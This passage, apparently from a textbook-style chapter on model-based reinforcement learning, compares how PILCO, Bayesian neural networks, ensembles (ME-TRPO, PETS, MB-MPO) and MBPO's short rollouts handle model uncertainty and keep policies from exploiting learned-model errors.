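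To evaluate a policy, PILCO starts with a Gaussian distribution over states. The policy turns it into a distribution over actions, and the Gaussian process turns the two together into a distribution over the change in state, $\Delta$. Leaving aside randomness in the environment, the variance of each component is

$$\operatorname{Var}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_x[v(x)] + \operatorname{Var}_x[m(x)].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_x[v(x)]$ comes from uncertainty about the dynamics, and $\operatorname{Var}_x[m(x)]$ comes from uncertainty about the current state and action. The exact result is usually not Gaussian, so PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, an approximation called *moment matching*. It then repeats the calculation for the next time step. In the simulated cart-pole task, a rollout has 25 time steps of 0.1 seconds each.

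PILCO adds up the expected cost at every step. Because all of these calculations have exact formulas, it can differentiate the total with respect to the policy's parameters and improve the policy with a standard optimizer. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) notes that moment matching gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima than following a set of sampled states. After improving the policy, PILCO runs it on the real system, refits the model with the new data, and repeats the process.

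Deisenroth and colleagues tested how much the uncertainty matters by keeping the Gaussian process's mean but discarding its variance. On the simulated cart and pole, the success rate fell from 94.52 percent to zero.

This failure occurred because the optimizer had no gradient to follow. Random initial actions rarely bring the pole near the upright position, so the model has to extrapolate there. Without the variance, the predicted runs ended in arbitrary places far from the target, where the cost is nearly flat. The policy therefore probably did badly in the model as well. The result is often relevant to arguments about model exploitation, but this was a different kind of failure. Schneider's crash is closer to exploitation, because his planner chose the path that looked best in the model.

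### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The Wet-Chicken benchmark makes the difference between two sources of uncertainty easy to see. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) uses this benchmark, in which a canoeist paddles on a river that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the canoe gets closer to the edge, but going over sends it back to the start. Turbulence pushes the canoe randomly at every step.

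No amount of data would let a model predict the next push, because the environment itself is random. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty. If nobody had recorded the current along one bank, predictions there would also be uncertain, but more recordings would reduce that uncertainty. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from having too little data.

Suppose the model correctly gives the canoe a 10 percent chance of capsizing at a certain spot. The model return already includes capsizes at the right rate, so the canoeist can expect the same average reward in reality. Along the unrecorded bank, the model might put the chance at 1 percent when it is really 50 percent, and an optimizer would favor the bank because of that error. Only epistemic uncertainty therefore shows where exploitation is likely. A planner that avoids all uncertainty would also avoid turbulent water that the model predicts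 well, and could give up real reward by doing so.

Low epistemic uncertainty doesn't guarantee an accurate model, though. Near the waterfall, the canoe's next position is either just short of the edge or back at the start. The Gaussian process has to cover both outcomes with one bell curve, and more data would reduce its epistemic uncertainty without giving the curve a second peak.

### Bayesian neural networks

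A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. It can therefore express epistemic uncertainty, and it can learn from more data than a Gaussian process can easily handle. Depeweg and colleagues also gave their network a random input to represent aleatoric uncertainty. They used one set of sampled weights throughout each rollout because the true dynamics are unknown but fixed, and drew a new random input at every step because disturbances such as turbulence keep changing. They trained the policy on its average performance over many such rollouts.

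On Wet-Chicken, each model was fitted to 2,500 random transitions. The reward is minus the distance to the waterfall, and a strong planner used as an upper bound scored −2.34.

| Dynamics model | Squared error on test data | Log-likelihood of test data | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 1.289 | −1.755 | −2.71 |
| Gaussian process | 1.359 | −1.722 | −3.05 |
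| Bayesian neural network | 1.347 | −1.057 | −2.37 |

The ordinary network had the lowest squared error but produced a clearly worse policy than the Bayesian one. Squared error measures only how close the average prediction is. Log-likelihood is higher when the model gives more probability to what actually happened, and it distinguishes the Bayesian network from the other two. But Depeweg and colleagues did not test the uncertain weights and the random input separately. The improvement may have come mostly from representing turbulence correctly, in which case we can learn little from it about exploitation.

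Computing the distribution over weights exactly is infeasible, and the choice of approximation also affects performance. Depeweg and colleagues used a separate bell curve for each weight. When they fitted the curves by *variational Bayes*, a common method that tends to concentrate on one group of plausible weights, the average reward was only −2.67. For the network in the table, they used a fitting criterion that covers more of the plausible weights.

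On a simulated industrial plant with 70,000 training transitions, the Bayesian network's policy scored −174, compared with −285 for the Gaussian process. Depeweg and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian process's uncertainty became too large over the 75-step rollouts. If every policy's predicted outcome is very uncertain, a planner has little basis for choosing between policies. They also reported good results for policies trained on gas turbine data, but they tested those policies in another neural network trained on recordings of the turbine, so they did not measure how the policies would perform on the turbine itself.

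### Cost and overconfidence

PILCO's computing time grows with the square of the number of data points and, with moment matching, roughly with the cube of the number of state dimensions. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximate Gaussian process after 300 points, which is only 30 seconds of cart-pole data. With the 3,000 transitions that Kurutach and colleagues collected in a single round, each prediction would take about 100 times as long as with 300. Ensembles of ordinary networks later became a substitute that requires less computation.

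Faster approximations can make the planner overconfident. Deisenroth and colleagues also tried replacing the Gaussian process's mean function with a straight line around the current prediction. This was five to ten times faster than moment matching, but success on the cart and pole fell from about 95 to 83 percent. They attribute most of the drop to underestimated variances.

Schneider's planner and PILCO both treat the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although a model that underestimates friction at one step will probably underestimate it at the next. Suppose the model is off by the same unknown amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. After 25 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 25 centimeters. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the figure would be only 5 centimeters. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge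 this problem, but say moment matching is usually conservative and PILCO's predictions in simulation were not usually overconfident. Depeweg and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by keeping one set of weights for a whole rollout.

The estimates also depend on the kernel. In the example with one recording, changing the length-scale from 1 to 3 lowers the variance at a distance of 3 from almost 1 to 0.64. If the true function varies more quickly than a length-scale of 3 implies, the variance will be too low where the model has no data.

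### When averaging favors uncertain states

Averaging lowers the value of an uncertain action only to the extent that its possible bad outcomes score poorly. If the robot gained 10 points for hitting the wall instead of losing 100, driving fast would average 64 points, and the planner would choose it despite the 40 percent chance of a crash.

PILCO's cost function can even favor uncertain predictions. The cost never exceeds 1, so when a state is far from the target, its cost can fall much more than it can rise. With the cost width of 0.25 meters from the simulated cart-pole task, and with distance simplified to one dimension, a state known to be 1 meter from the target has a cost of 0.9997. If the predicted position has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, the expected cost is 0.91, because the state might turn out to be near the target. At the target, the same uncertainty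 raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55.

Deisenroth and colleagues consider this useful exploration, because the policy tries poorly understood states and the next real run supplies the missing data. The preference changes when the cost function penalizes certain outcomes. In a task where hitting obstacles added to the cost, PILCO kept well away from the obstacles while its model was still uncertain and never hit one, even during training.

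Offline reinforcement learning collects no new data to correct the model, so the same preference for uncertain states could produce a policy that fails in deployment. Offline methods often subtract an uncertainty estimate from the reward, which makes the policy less likely to choose actions with uncertain predictions, even when their average return is high.

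## Ensembles of learned models

An ensemble is a group of ordinary networks whose disagreement gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The networks, called members, usually have the same structure and learn the same task. They differ in their random initial weights and the order in which they process the training data.

Some methods also give each member its own version of the data. In *bootstrapping*, each version consists of $N$ transitions drawn at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded ones. Some transitions therefore appear several times in a member's data, and about 37 percent don't appear at all.

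Members of an ensemble tend to agree where recordings are plentiful, because training corrects all of them toward the same recorded outcomes. Where recordings are scarce, each member's prediction depends on chance differences in initial weights and training. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) studied this with a simple task in which a point has to move to the center of a square. The models were more accurate near the center, where most of the recordings were made because the policy moved the point there.

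*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, measures disagreement by the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean. For $K$ members with predictions $\hat f_k(s,a)$ and mean prediction $\mu(s,a)$, this is

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat f_k(s,a) - \mu(s,a) \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose five members predict that a push will move a cart by 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimeters. The mean is 10 and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.4. If they predict 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 centimeters, the mean is still 10, but the disagreement is 32. A more cautious measure is the largest difference between any two members' predictions. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this measure to predicted rewards.

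### ME-TRPO

Kurutach and colleagues designed Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization (ME-TRPO) to stop the exploitation they had seen with a single model. It keeps the basic training loop but trains $K$ networks on the same recordings. The networks differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training batches.

At each step of a rollout, the program picks a random member of the ensemble to predict the next state. A 100-step rollout with five members therefore uses each member about 20 times.

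The policy then improves by trust-region updates. A *trust region* is a limit on how much one update may change the policy, and TRPO measures the change by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. In a state $s$, this is

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\right],$$

which is zero if the old and new policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and grows as they diverge. Each update looks for the largest improvement in predicted return that keeps the average of $D(s)$ over the visited states below 0.01. If actions follow a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation, this lets the average action move by about 0.14 standard deviations. The limit applies to one update at a time, so a long series of updates can still take the policy far from the data.

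The program also uses the members to decide when to stop training the policy. After every five updates, it estimates the policy's return in each member separately and checks whether the return has improved in more than 70 percent of them, which means at least four if there are five members. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the round ends and the program collects new real data.

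Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 models. They report that performance kept improving as they added models, but they published only learning curves, so it is hard to tell how much going from 10 to 20 helped. A run took about 4.6 days on the ant task and four days on the humanoid task.

### Why switching members at every step works

How well an ensemble prevents the policy from exploiting model errors depends on how the program combines the members' predictions. Kurutach and colleagues compared several ways of producing the next state in ME-TRPO with five members, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. They picked a random member at every step, kept one random member for a whole rollout, used the members' mean or median prediction, or drew from a normal distribution fitted to the predictions. They also tried using only one model throughout. Picking a random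 member at every step was the most robust across the tasks. With the mean or the median, the policy still overfitted to the model, and its performance on the half-cheetah declined in later rounds.

The mean of the members' predictions is always the same for a given state and action, so a policy trained on it still learns in one fixed simulator. Averaging cancels some of the members' errors, but the optimizer can exploit the rest. A median is less sensitive to one extreme member, but it is also fixed. Wellmer and Kwok similarly found that averaging over many selections of units removed the benefit of dropout.

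When each rollout uses a single member throughout, the policy trains on the average of the members' returns. Suppose a change to the policy raises the return by 500 in one flawed member and lowers it by 50 in each of the other four. The average return still rises by 60, so the optimizer makes the change. The 70 percent rule would catch this case because the return improves in only one of the five members, but only after the optimizer has updated the policy.

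Switching to a randomly chosen ensemble member at every step makes it nearly impossible for a policy to exploit one member's errors over many steps. Suppose an exploit needs ten consecutive steps in the same flawed member of a five-member ensemble. It can work in one rollout out of five if the member stays fixed, but with random switching, the chance of drawing that member ten times in a row is about one in ten million.

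An exploit that takes only one step is harder to prevent. If one of five members wrongly predicts a jump of 5 meters and the others predict no movement, the expected movement is 1 meter whether the program averages the predictions or picks a member at random. Switching members can still help afterward, because the policy has to continue from whichever state the chosen member predicted and can't rely on always reaching the same favorable one.

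This result conflicts with the reasoning of Depeweg and colleagues, who kept one set of weights for a whole rollout because the true dynamics don't change from step to step. A simulator that switches members during a rollout has dynamics that keep changing, and it understates how far a consistent error would accumulate. Its robustness in these tests suggests that disrupting the policy's exploits mattered more than representing uncertainty accurately.

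The stopping rule mattered less. Ending each round after a fixed number of updates also worked well when Kurutach and colleagues chose the right number. The 70 percent rule worked across tasks without that tuning, although its threshold and the number of failures it allows also have to be set.

### PETS

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) combined an ensemble with planning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Boney and colleagues later used this method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), to compare planners on the half-cheetah.

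Each of its five networks trains on its own bootstrapped data and predicts a bell curve instead of a single next state. For one state variable with predicted mean $m$, predicted variance $v$ and actual outcome $s'$, the training loss is

$$\frac{(m - s')^2}{v} + \log v .$$

The first term is large when the network makes a large error but predicts a small variance, and the second increases when the predicted variance is needlessly large. The loss is lowest when $v$ equals the typical squared error for similar inputs, so the variance can represent randomness in the environment. Far from the data, training doesn't determine the variance, which can be much too small or much too large. Chua and colleagues warn that this can disrupt planning.

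To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS starts 20 simulated copies of the current state, called *particles*. It draws each particle's next state at random from one member's bell curve. In one version, a particle switches to a random member at every step, as in ME-TRPO. In the other, it keeps the same member throughout, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Scatter among particles that share a member represents aleatoric uncertainty, and differences between the averages of these groups represent epistemic uncertainty.

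PETS then scores the sequence by its average reward over all the particles. It uses the cross-entropy method to find a good sequence and replans after every action. Like PILCO, it averages over possible outcomes and doesn't penalize disagreement itself.

On four simulated tasks, including the half-cheetah and a robot arm with seven joints, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method. On the half-cheetah, it used 125 times less data than PPO and eight times less than Soft Actor-Critic, a more data-efficient method. A Gaussian process did slightly better on the cart and pole but was too slow for the larger tasks. The learning curves show the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten experiments, so they can never go down and would not show any later drop in performance caused by exploitation.

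Chua and colleagues also tested what each part contributed. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart and pole, and single deterministic networks did worst. The other two models fell in between, with a single probabilistic network slightly ahead of an ensemble of deterministic ones. This is some evidence against the idea that ensembles work mainly through disagreement, because a single network cannot produce any. The probabilistic network's random predictions may have made exploits less reliable, as higher temperatures did in *World Models*, or its training loss may have given better predictions.

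PETS's performance depended only slightly on how it passed uncertainty from one step to the next, even when it used the mean prediction. Using the mean was a serious weakness in ME-TRPO but did less damage in PETS, perhaps because PETS replans from a real state at every step.

### Training a policy to adapt to each member

A policy that has to do well in every member at once can become too cautious where the members disagree. Clavera and colleagues proposed Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization (MB-MPO), which trains a policy to adapt quickly to any of them. If $J_k(\theta)$ is the return in member $k$ of a policy with parameters $\theta$, MB-MPO maximizes

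$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(\theta'_k), \qquad \theta'_k = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_k(\theta).$$

For each model in the ensemble, the program takes one gradient step from the original policy parameters toward higher return in that model, then evaluates the adapted policy. It then changes the original parameters so that these steps lead to higher returns. The step size $\alpha$ was 0.001. With a step size of zero, the policy does not adapt to the individual models, and Clavera and colleagues describe ME-TRPO as essentially this special case.

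One behavior works in all the members where they agree and can become part of the original policy, but the policy has to remain easy to change where they disagree. On the task with the point and the square, a single gradient step changed the policy more in regions where the members disagreed more.

The adapted policies also collect the real data. Each tends to exploit the errors of its own model in the ensemble, so running it in the real environment provides data about those errors. Collecting data this way improved performance by 12 percent on the half-cheetah and 11 percent on a two-legged walker, compared with using the original policy.

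Each round used 4,000 real steps and five networks. On six simulated tasks, MB-MPO matched the final performance of model-free methods, using 10 to 100 times less data on locomotion. It also learned faster than ME-TRPO, which converged to worse policies on the more complex bodies.

The difference was especially clear on a longer half-cheetah task, with episodes of 1,000 steps instead of 100 or 200. Clavera and colleagues trained three policies with adaptation and three without. All three with adaptation reached the best performance. The three without it were unstable; one got stuck, and another lost good behavior it had already learned. Three policies per method is a small sample, but the results suggest that training on an ensemble doesn't guarantee stability when rollouts are long.

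### Do ensembles work by smoothing the value function?

Zheng and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* that ensembles help because their varied predictions make the value function smoother. They question the usual explanation, which is that ensembles work because they represent epistemic uncertainty.

MBPO, a method by Janner and colleagues, trains a policy and a value function on data from learned models. The value function can amplify a model's errors. If its output changes by at most $L$ (a *Lipschitz constant*) for each unit of change in the state, an error of size $\epsilon$ in the predicted state changes the predicted value by at most $L\epsilon$. With an error of 0.01, the value can be off by up to 10 if $L$ is 1,000, but only by up to 1 if $L$ is 100.

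On the humanoid, an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks led to much better policies than a single deterministic network, although the two had similar squared prediction errors. The value function trained with the ensemble was also much smoother. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that when the ensemble's members make different predictions, the value function learns from a spread of nearby states, which evens out its sharpest changes.

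To test the idea, they went back to a single deterministic network and smoothed the value function directly. Their method, *robust regularization*, searches near each state during training for the small change that alters the value most, and adds a penalty for that difference to the loss. Across five MuJoCo tasks, with eight runs each, the single network matched or outperformed the ensemble. On the humanoid task, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60 percent as much real data.

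| Method | Computing time, walker | Computing time, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic network | 29.6 hours | 34.0 hours |
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | 60.0 hours | 62.3 hours |
| Single network with robust regularization | 45.4 hours | 48.3 hours |

Regularization took about 23 percent less time than the ensemble. On the walker, random changes to the state worked much worse than deliberately chosen ones. Smoothing the value function everywhere by limiting the weights of each layer hardly helped on the three harder bodies, probably because a value function also needs to change sharply in some places. On a simple pendulum, very low and very high limits on $L$ both worsened performance.

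These results are good evidence that MBPO doesn't need an ensemble to reach high returns on these tasks, but weaker evidence about why ensembles help in general. In PETS, which has no value function because its planner adds up predicted rewards, an ensemble of probabilistic networks still outperformed a single one on most tasks, so ensembles probably help in more than one way. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that with only one model, methods that rely on disagreement between models would need another way to estimate uncertainty.

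### Errors that every member shares

Averaging can only remove errors that differ between members. Suppose member $k$'s error on some prediction is $c + d_k$, where $c$ is the same for every member and the $d_k$ are independent. Let the total error variance be $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the fraction of it that comes from $c$. The error variance of the average prediction is then

$$r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{K}.$$

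If the members of an ensemble share half of their error variance, averaging five of them reduces the error variance to 60 percent of a single model's, and averaging 20 reduces it to 52.5 percent. Adding more members cannot reduce it below 50 percent.

In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, ten were unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 3, and an agent using one model picked one of these ten about 80 percent of the time. The table gives this percentage for an agent that uses the average of several models.

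| Members | Unfamiliar action wins, independent errors | Unfamiliar action wins, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 25% | 65% |
| 20 | 4% | 60% |

An ensemble of 20 models nearly solves the problem of policies exploiting model errors if those errors are independent across models. But if the models have half their error variance in common, going from one model to five helps somewhat, and going from five to 20 helps very little.

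Disagreement between members also fails to measure the errors they share. Because $c$ shifts every member's prediction equally, it cancels when we subtract the mean, and the expected disagreement is only $(1 - 1/K)(1-r)\sigma^2$. With five members and $r = 0.9$, the expected disagreement is $0.08\sigma^2$, while the average prediction has an error variance of $0.92\sigma^2$. In terms of standard deviations, the error is more than three times as large as the disagreement.

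Ensemble members can easily share errors because they learn from the same recordings. If the recordings never show a square piece getting stuck on a stick, every member may predict that it slides on. Missing inputs, such as the ground-contact information that Kurutach and colleagues left out, have a similar effect, because no choice of initial weights can make up for them.

Selecting policies by their returns across an ensemble also favors policies that exploit errors shared by its members. A policy that exploits an error in one member usually gains return in that member only, so ME-TRPO's 70 percent rule will probably reject it, but a policy that exploits a favorable error in all of them will always pass.

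An experiment by Clavera and colleagues comes close to testing this. On the half-cheetah, they added an error to every prediction of five models. In each round, they drew each model's average error at random between zero and a maximum. These offsets were all in the same direction, so they only partly canceled. By the formula above, the models shared three quarters of the offsets' mean squared value, and averaging five models would leave 80 percent of it. ME-TRPO failed to learn when the maximum was 0.5 or 1.0, while MB-MPO still learned to run forward. Clavera and colleagues did not try offsets of the same size in random directions, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the models sharing errors and how much from the size of the errors.

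### How well disagreement tracks real error

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can show which predictions are likely to be worse than others and indicate how large the errors are. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested both uses on RWM-U, a method for training a policy for a four-legged robot entirely from recorded data. The released model has five members, and RWM-U uses their disagreement to lower the reward for uncertain predictions.

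The ensemble's disagreement ranked errors well over 100 predicted steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and actual error, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. But the disagreement was far too small compared with the errors. If it had been the right size, about 68 percent of errors would have been within one standard deviation. Only 16 percent were at a single step, and 4.6 percent over 100 steps.

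One reason is that the five members share a large common network, called a trunk, and each adds only a small output network of its own, so 89 percent of a member's parameters are identical to those of every other member. Singh trained new models with and without a shared trunk and compared them on four held-out stretches of data. At one step, the squared error was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied when the members shared a trunk, and 2.6 times when they were fully separate. Separate networks therefore reduced the problem but didn't solve it, as we would expect if they still shared some errors from the data.

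The other reason is that RWM-U's software feeds the members' mean prediction back to all of them after every step. Since each step starts from the same state for every member, their differences never accumulate, although the error does. When Singh had each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 33 percent.

Multiplying RWM-U's disagreement by a fixed number would not correct its scale, because the necessary factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 31 over 100 steps. *HopCast* (2025), which tests uncertainty estimates in PETS-style planning, notes that wrongly sized uncertainty makes a planner's choices too optimistic or too conservative. Singh used 200 seconds of data from one robot and trained no policies, so the error's effect on RWM-U's own policies is unknown.

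Disagreement within an ensemble can fail even to rank predictions by their error when actions are unfamiliar, which is when an agent most needs an estimate of that error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five models that predicted future images of a simulated cheetah, represented as features from a shared image network. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy for the task. With random actions it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

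The correlations were 0.78 and 0.42 for two other kinds of world model, in tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Vakalis tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, which helped slightly with the first five predictors but made the ranking slightly worse for the other two kinds. Vakalis also cites Berger and colleagues (2026), who saw disagreement fall during a rollout while the physical error grew.

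Neither Singh nor Vakalis measured disagreement after training a policy against the ensemble. An optimizer that avoids disagreement could move toward errors that all members share, which would probably make the correlation lower than in these tests.

### Ensembles and large world models

Researchers still use ensembles of separate networks when the networks are small. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, trains an ensemble to model multiplayer games. Training five copies of a large video model would take about five times as much computation as training one. Sharing a trunk, as RWM-U does, is one way to reduce the computation. It is unclear how widely the largest world models use ensembles.

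*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) estimates uncertainty by generating several videos from a single model. This avoids training copies of the model but makes each estimate slower. All the videos come from the same weights, so if the model makes the same mistake every time, comparing the videos won't reveal it.

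## Short rollouts from real states

Because an ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members share, some methods also limit how long the policy runs in the model. They stop each rollout after a few steps and begin the next one from a recorded state, so small errors have less time to build up.

### How errors compound

Each predicted state in a rollout is the input for the next prediction, so an error in one state affects all later predictions. The error may also lead the rollout to a state unlike any in the recordings, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

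If each step of a rollout has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and the rollout never recovers from a wrong step, the chance that it is still right after $k$ steps is $0.99^k$.

| Rollout length | Chance that every step is right | Average share of steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 15 | 86% | 92% |
| 200 | 13% | 43% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10% |

A thousand one-step rollouts, each from a real state, would contain about 990 good transitions on average, compared with about 99 in a single 1,000-step rollout.

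In practice, a learned model's errors usually build up over time. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of a simulated hopper's motion and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The predicted movements spread increasingly far apart, and the regular hopping gradually disappeared from their average. A policy that reacts to the current state might stay closer to the real motion than a fixed list of actions does.

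Better training of the model helps only up to a point. Talvitie proposed training models on their own imperfect predictions to reduce compounding errors. But *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) cites later work by Holland, Talvitie and Bowling in which errors eventually overwhelmed the useful information in the rollouts, despite training designed to limit compounding.

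### Model-based policy optimization

Janner and colleagues call their method model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It trains an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks on all the real transitions collected so far to predict the next state and reward. For every step the agent takes in the real environment, MBPO picks 400 recorded states at random. From each one, it runs the current policy for $k$ steps in the ensemble, choosing a random member at every step as in ME-TRPO. It stores the predicted transitions and makes 20 to 40 policy updates with them before the next real step.

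The updates use Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free method that is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from transitions produced by a different policy. SAC trains a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, it moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The value at $s'$ stands in for all later rewards, so a single predicted step is enough for an update.

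This means rollouts don't have to be as long as the task. In ME-TRPO, the model had to predict a whole run from the start. MBPO can train on the end of a 1,000-step run by starting rollouts there, because its recordings include real states from late in earlier runs. Janner and colleagues could therefore use the full 1,000-step tasks. The idea comes from Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which used one-step rollouts, and researchers still call such methods *Dyna-style*.

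However, shortening the rollouts doesn't change the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy still optimizes over roughly 100 steps, which is longer than the safe horizon, even when $k = 1$.

### What the return bounds allow

Janner and colleagues first derive a guarantee for policies trained on full-length rollouts. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average error, in total variation distance, on the states visited by the policy that collected the data, taken at the worst time step. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, then

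$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is an allowance for error. If a new policy's return in the model exceeds the old policy's real return by more than this allowance, the new policy must have a higher real return than the old one.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 and both error terms at 0.01, the allowance is $594 + 4 = 598$. Returns cannot exceed 100, so an allowance this large makes the guarantee useless. The change in policy contributes 400 of the 598, and the model's error on its own data contributes 198. Both error terms would have to fall to about 0.00017 to bring the allowance down to 10.

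A second bound covers short rollouts that branch off from real states. It compares the real return with that of a mixed run, in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to some point and the new policy then acts in the model for $k$ steps. After we combine two of its terms, the allowance is

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

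As $k$ grows, the first term shrinks because longer rollouts depend less on what the old policy did, and the last term grows because model errors accumulate. But each extra step lowers the first term by only $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the last by $(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least twice as much. The allowance is therefore always smallest at $k = 0$, so someone who took the bound literally would not use the model at all. In the example, the allowance is 204 at $k = 0$, 208 at $k = 1$ and 266 at $k = 15$.

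The $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the last term is a worst-case assumption about how much less accurate the model becomes when the policy changes. To measure the actual effect, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, continued to improve the policy, and tested the model on each later policy without retraining it. The model's error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

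They then replaced the assumption with $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error on the new policy's own states. With the same simplification, the allowance becomes

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Now another step is worthwhile as long as $\epsilon_{m'} < \gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$. If $\epsilon_\pi$ is 0.01, the best rollout length is 69 steps when $\epsilon_{m'}$ is 0.005, 11 steps when it is 0.009, and zero when it is above 0.01.

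Even in the most favorable of these cases, the allowance is about 169, so the bound guarantees nothing. Computing the bound also requires the model's error on the new policy's states, which the program can't measure without running that policy in the real environment. The bound gives a reason to expect a moderate $k$ to work best, but $k$ still has to be chosen by experiment.

### Results with different rollout lengths

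On the ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of movement on the hopper and 40 minutes on the two-legged walker. Janner and colleagues also ran SAC on the hopper without a model but with as many updates per real step as MBPO makes. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual, so most of MBPO's advantage there came from the predicted data rather than the extra updates.

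The best schedule on the hopper kept $k$ at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps and then raised it gradually to 15 by step 100,000. Keeping $k$ at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Janner and colleagues never raised $k$ above 1 for three of the six tasks, including the half-cheetah.

Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the hopper to learn effectively. Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough to predict 200 steps ahead, but the policy still did worse with rollouts of that length than with shorter ones. It seems a rollout can look accurate without being good training data.

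Janner and colleagues also checked for model exploitation by running a trained hopper policy in both the model and the real environment. The two returns were highly correlated. On the other tasks, where the models were not always as accurate, the model return was usually lower than the real return. This is stronger evidence against exploitation than the correlation, because a policy that exploited the model should have a model return that is too high. But MBPO also uses an ensemble, and they credit the combination of the ensemble and short rollouts, so we can't tell how much protection short rollouts would give with a single model.

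### Wrong values at the end of a rollout

The estimated return depends more on the value function when the rollout is shorter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant reward, one predicted step supplies 1 percent of the estimated return, and the value of the predicted next state supplies the other 99 percent. If the model predicts a state that can't occur, the agent never visits it and so never learns its true value. The state's estimated value then depends on the value network's initial weights and on how the network generalizes from other states.

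Aminmansour and colleagues call such estimates *hallucinated values*, and also apply the term to states that are reachable but rarely visited. Their example is BorderWorld, a two-dimensional room with a border that the agent can't enter. Moving west reduces the agent's horizontal position by one almost everywhere, so a network tends to predict the same result next to the western border, which would actually stop the agent.

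Reaching the goal in BorderWorld earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0, so no state has a true value above 1. Suppose the value function initially assigns 5 to states the agent has never visited. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for moving west into the border is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the agent prefers pushing against the wall to walking to the goal. Pushing against the wall can teach the model that the move fails, but it can't correct the value of the border state, because the agent never enters it. In a more complicated environment, training may never correct all such errors in the model.

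Aminmansour and colleagues propose predicting backward. A *predecessor model* starts from a real state and predicts which earlier state and action could have led there. The program then updates the imagined earlier state's value toward the real state's value, so it never updates a real state's value from an imagined one. This requires adding up the rewards over the whole backward rollout. If the program updated one step at a time, a backward rollout that reached an imagined state and then a real one would update the real state from the imagined one.

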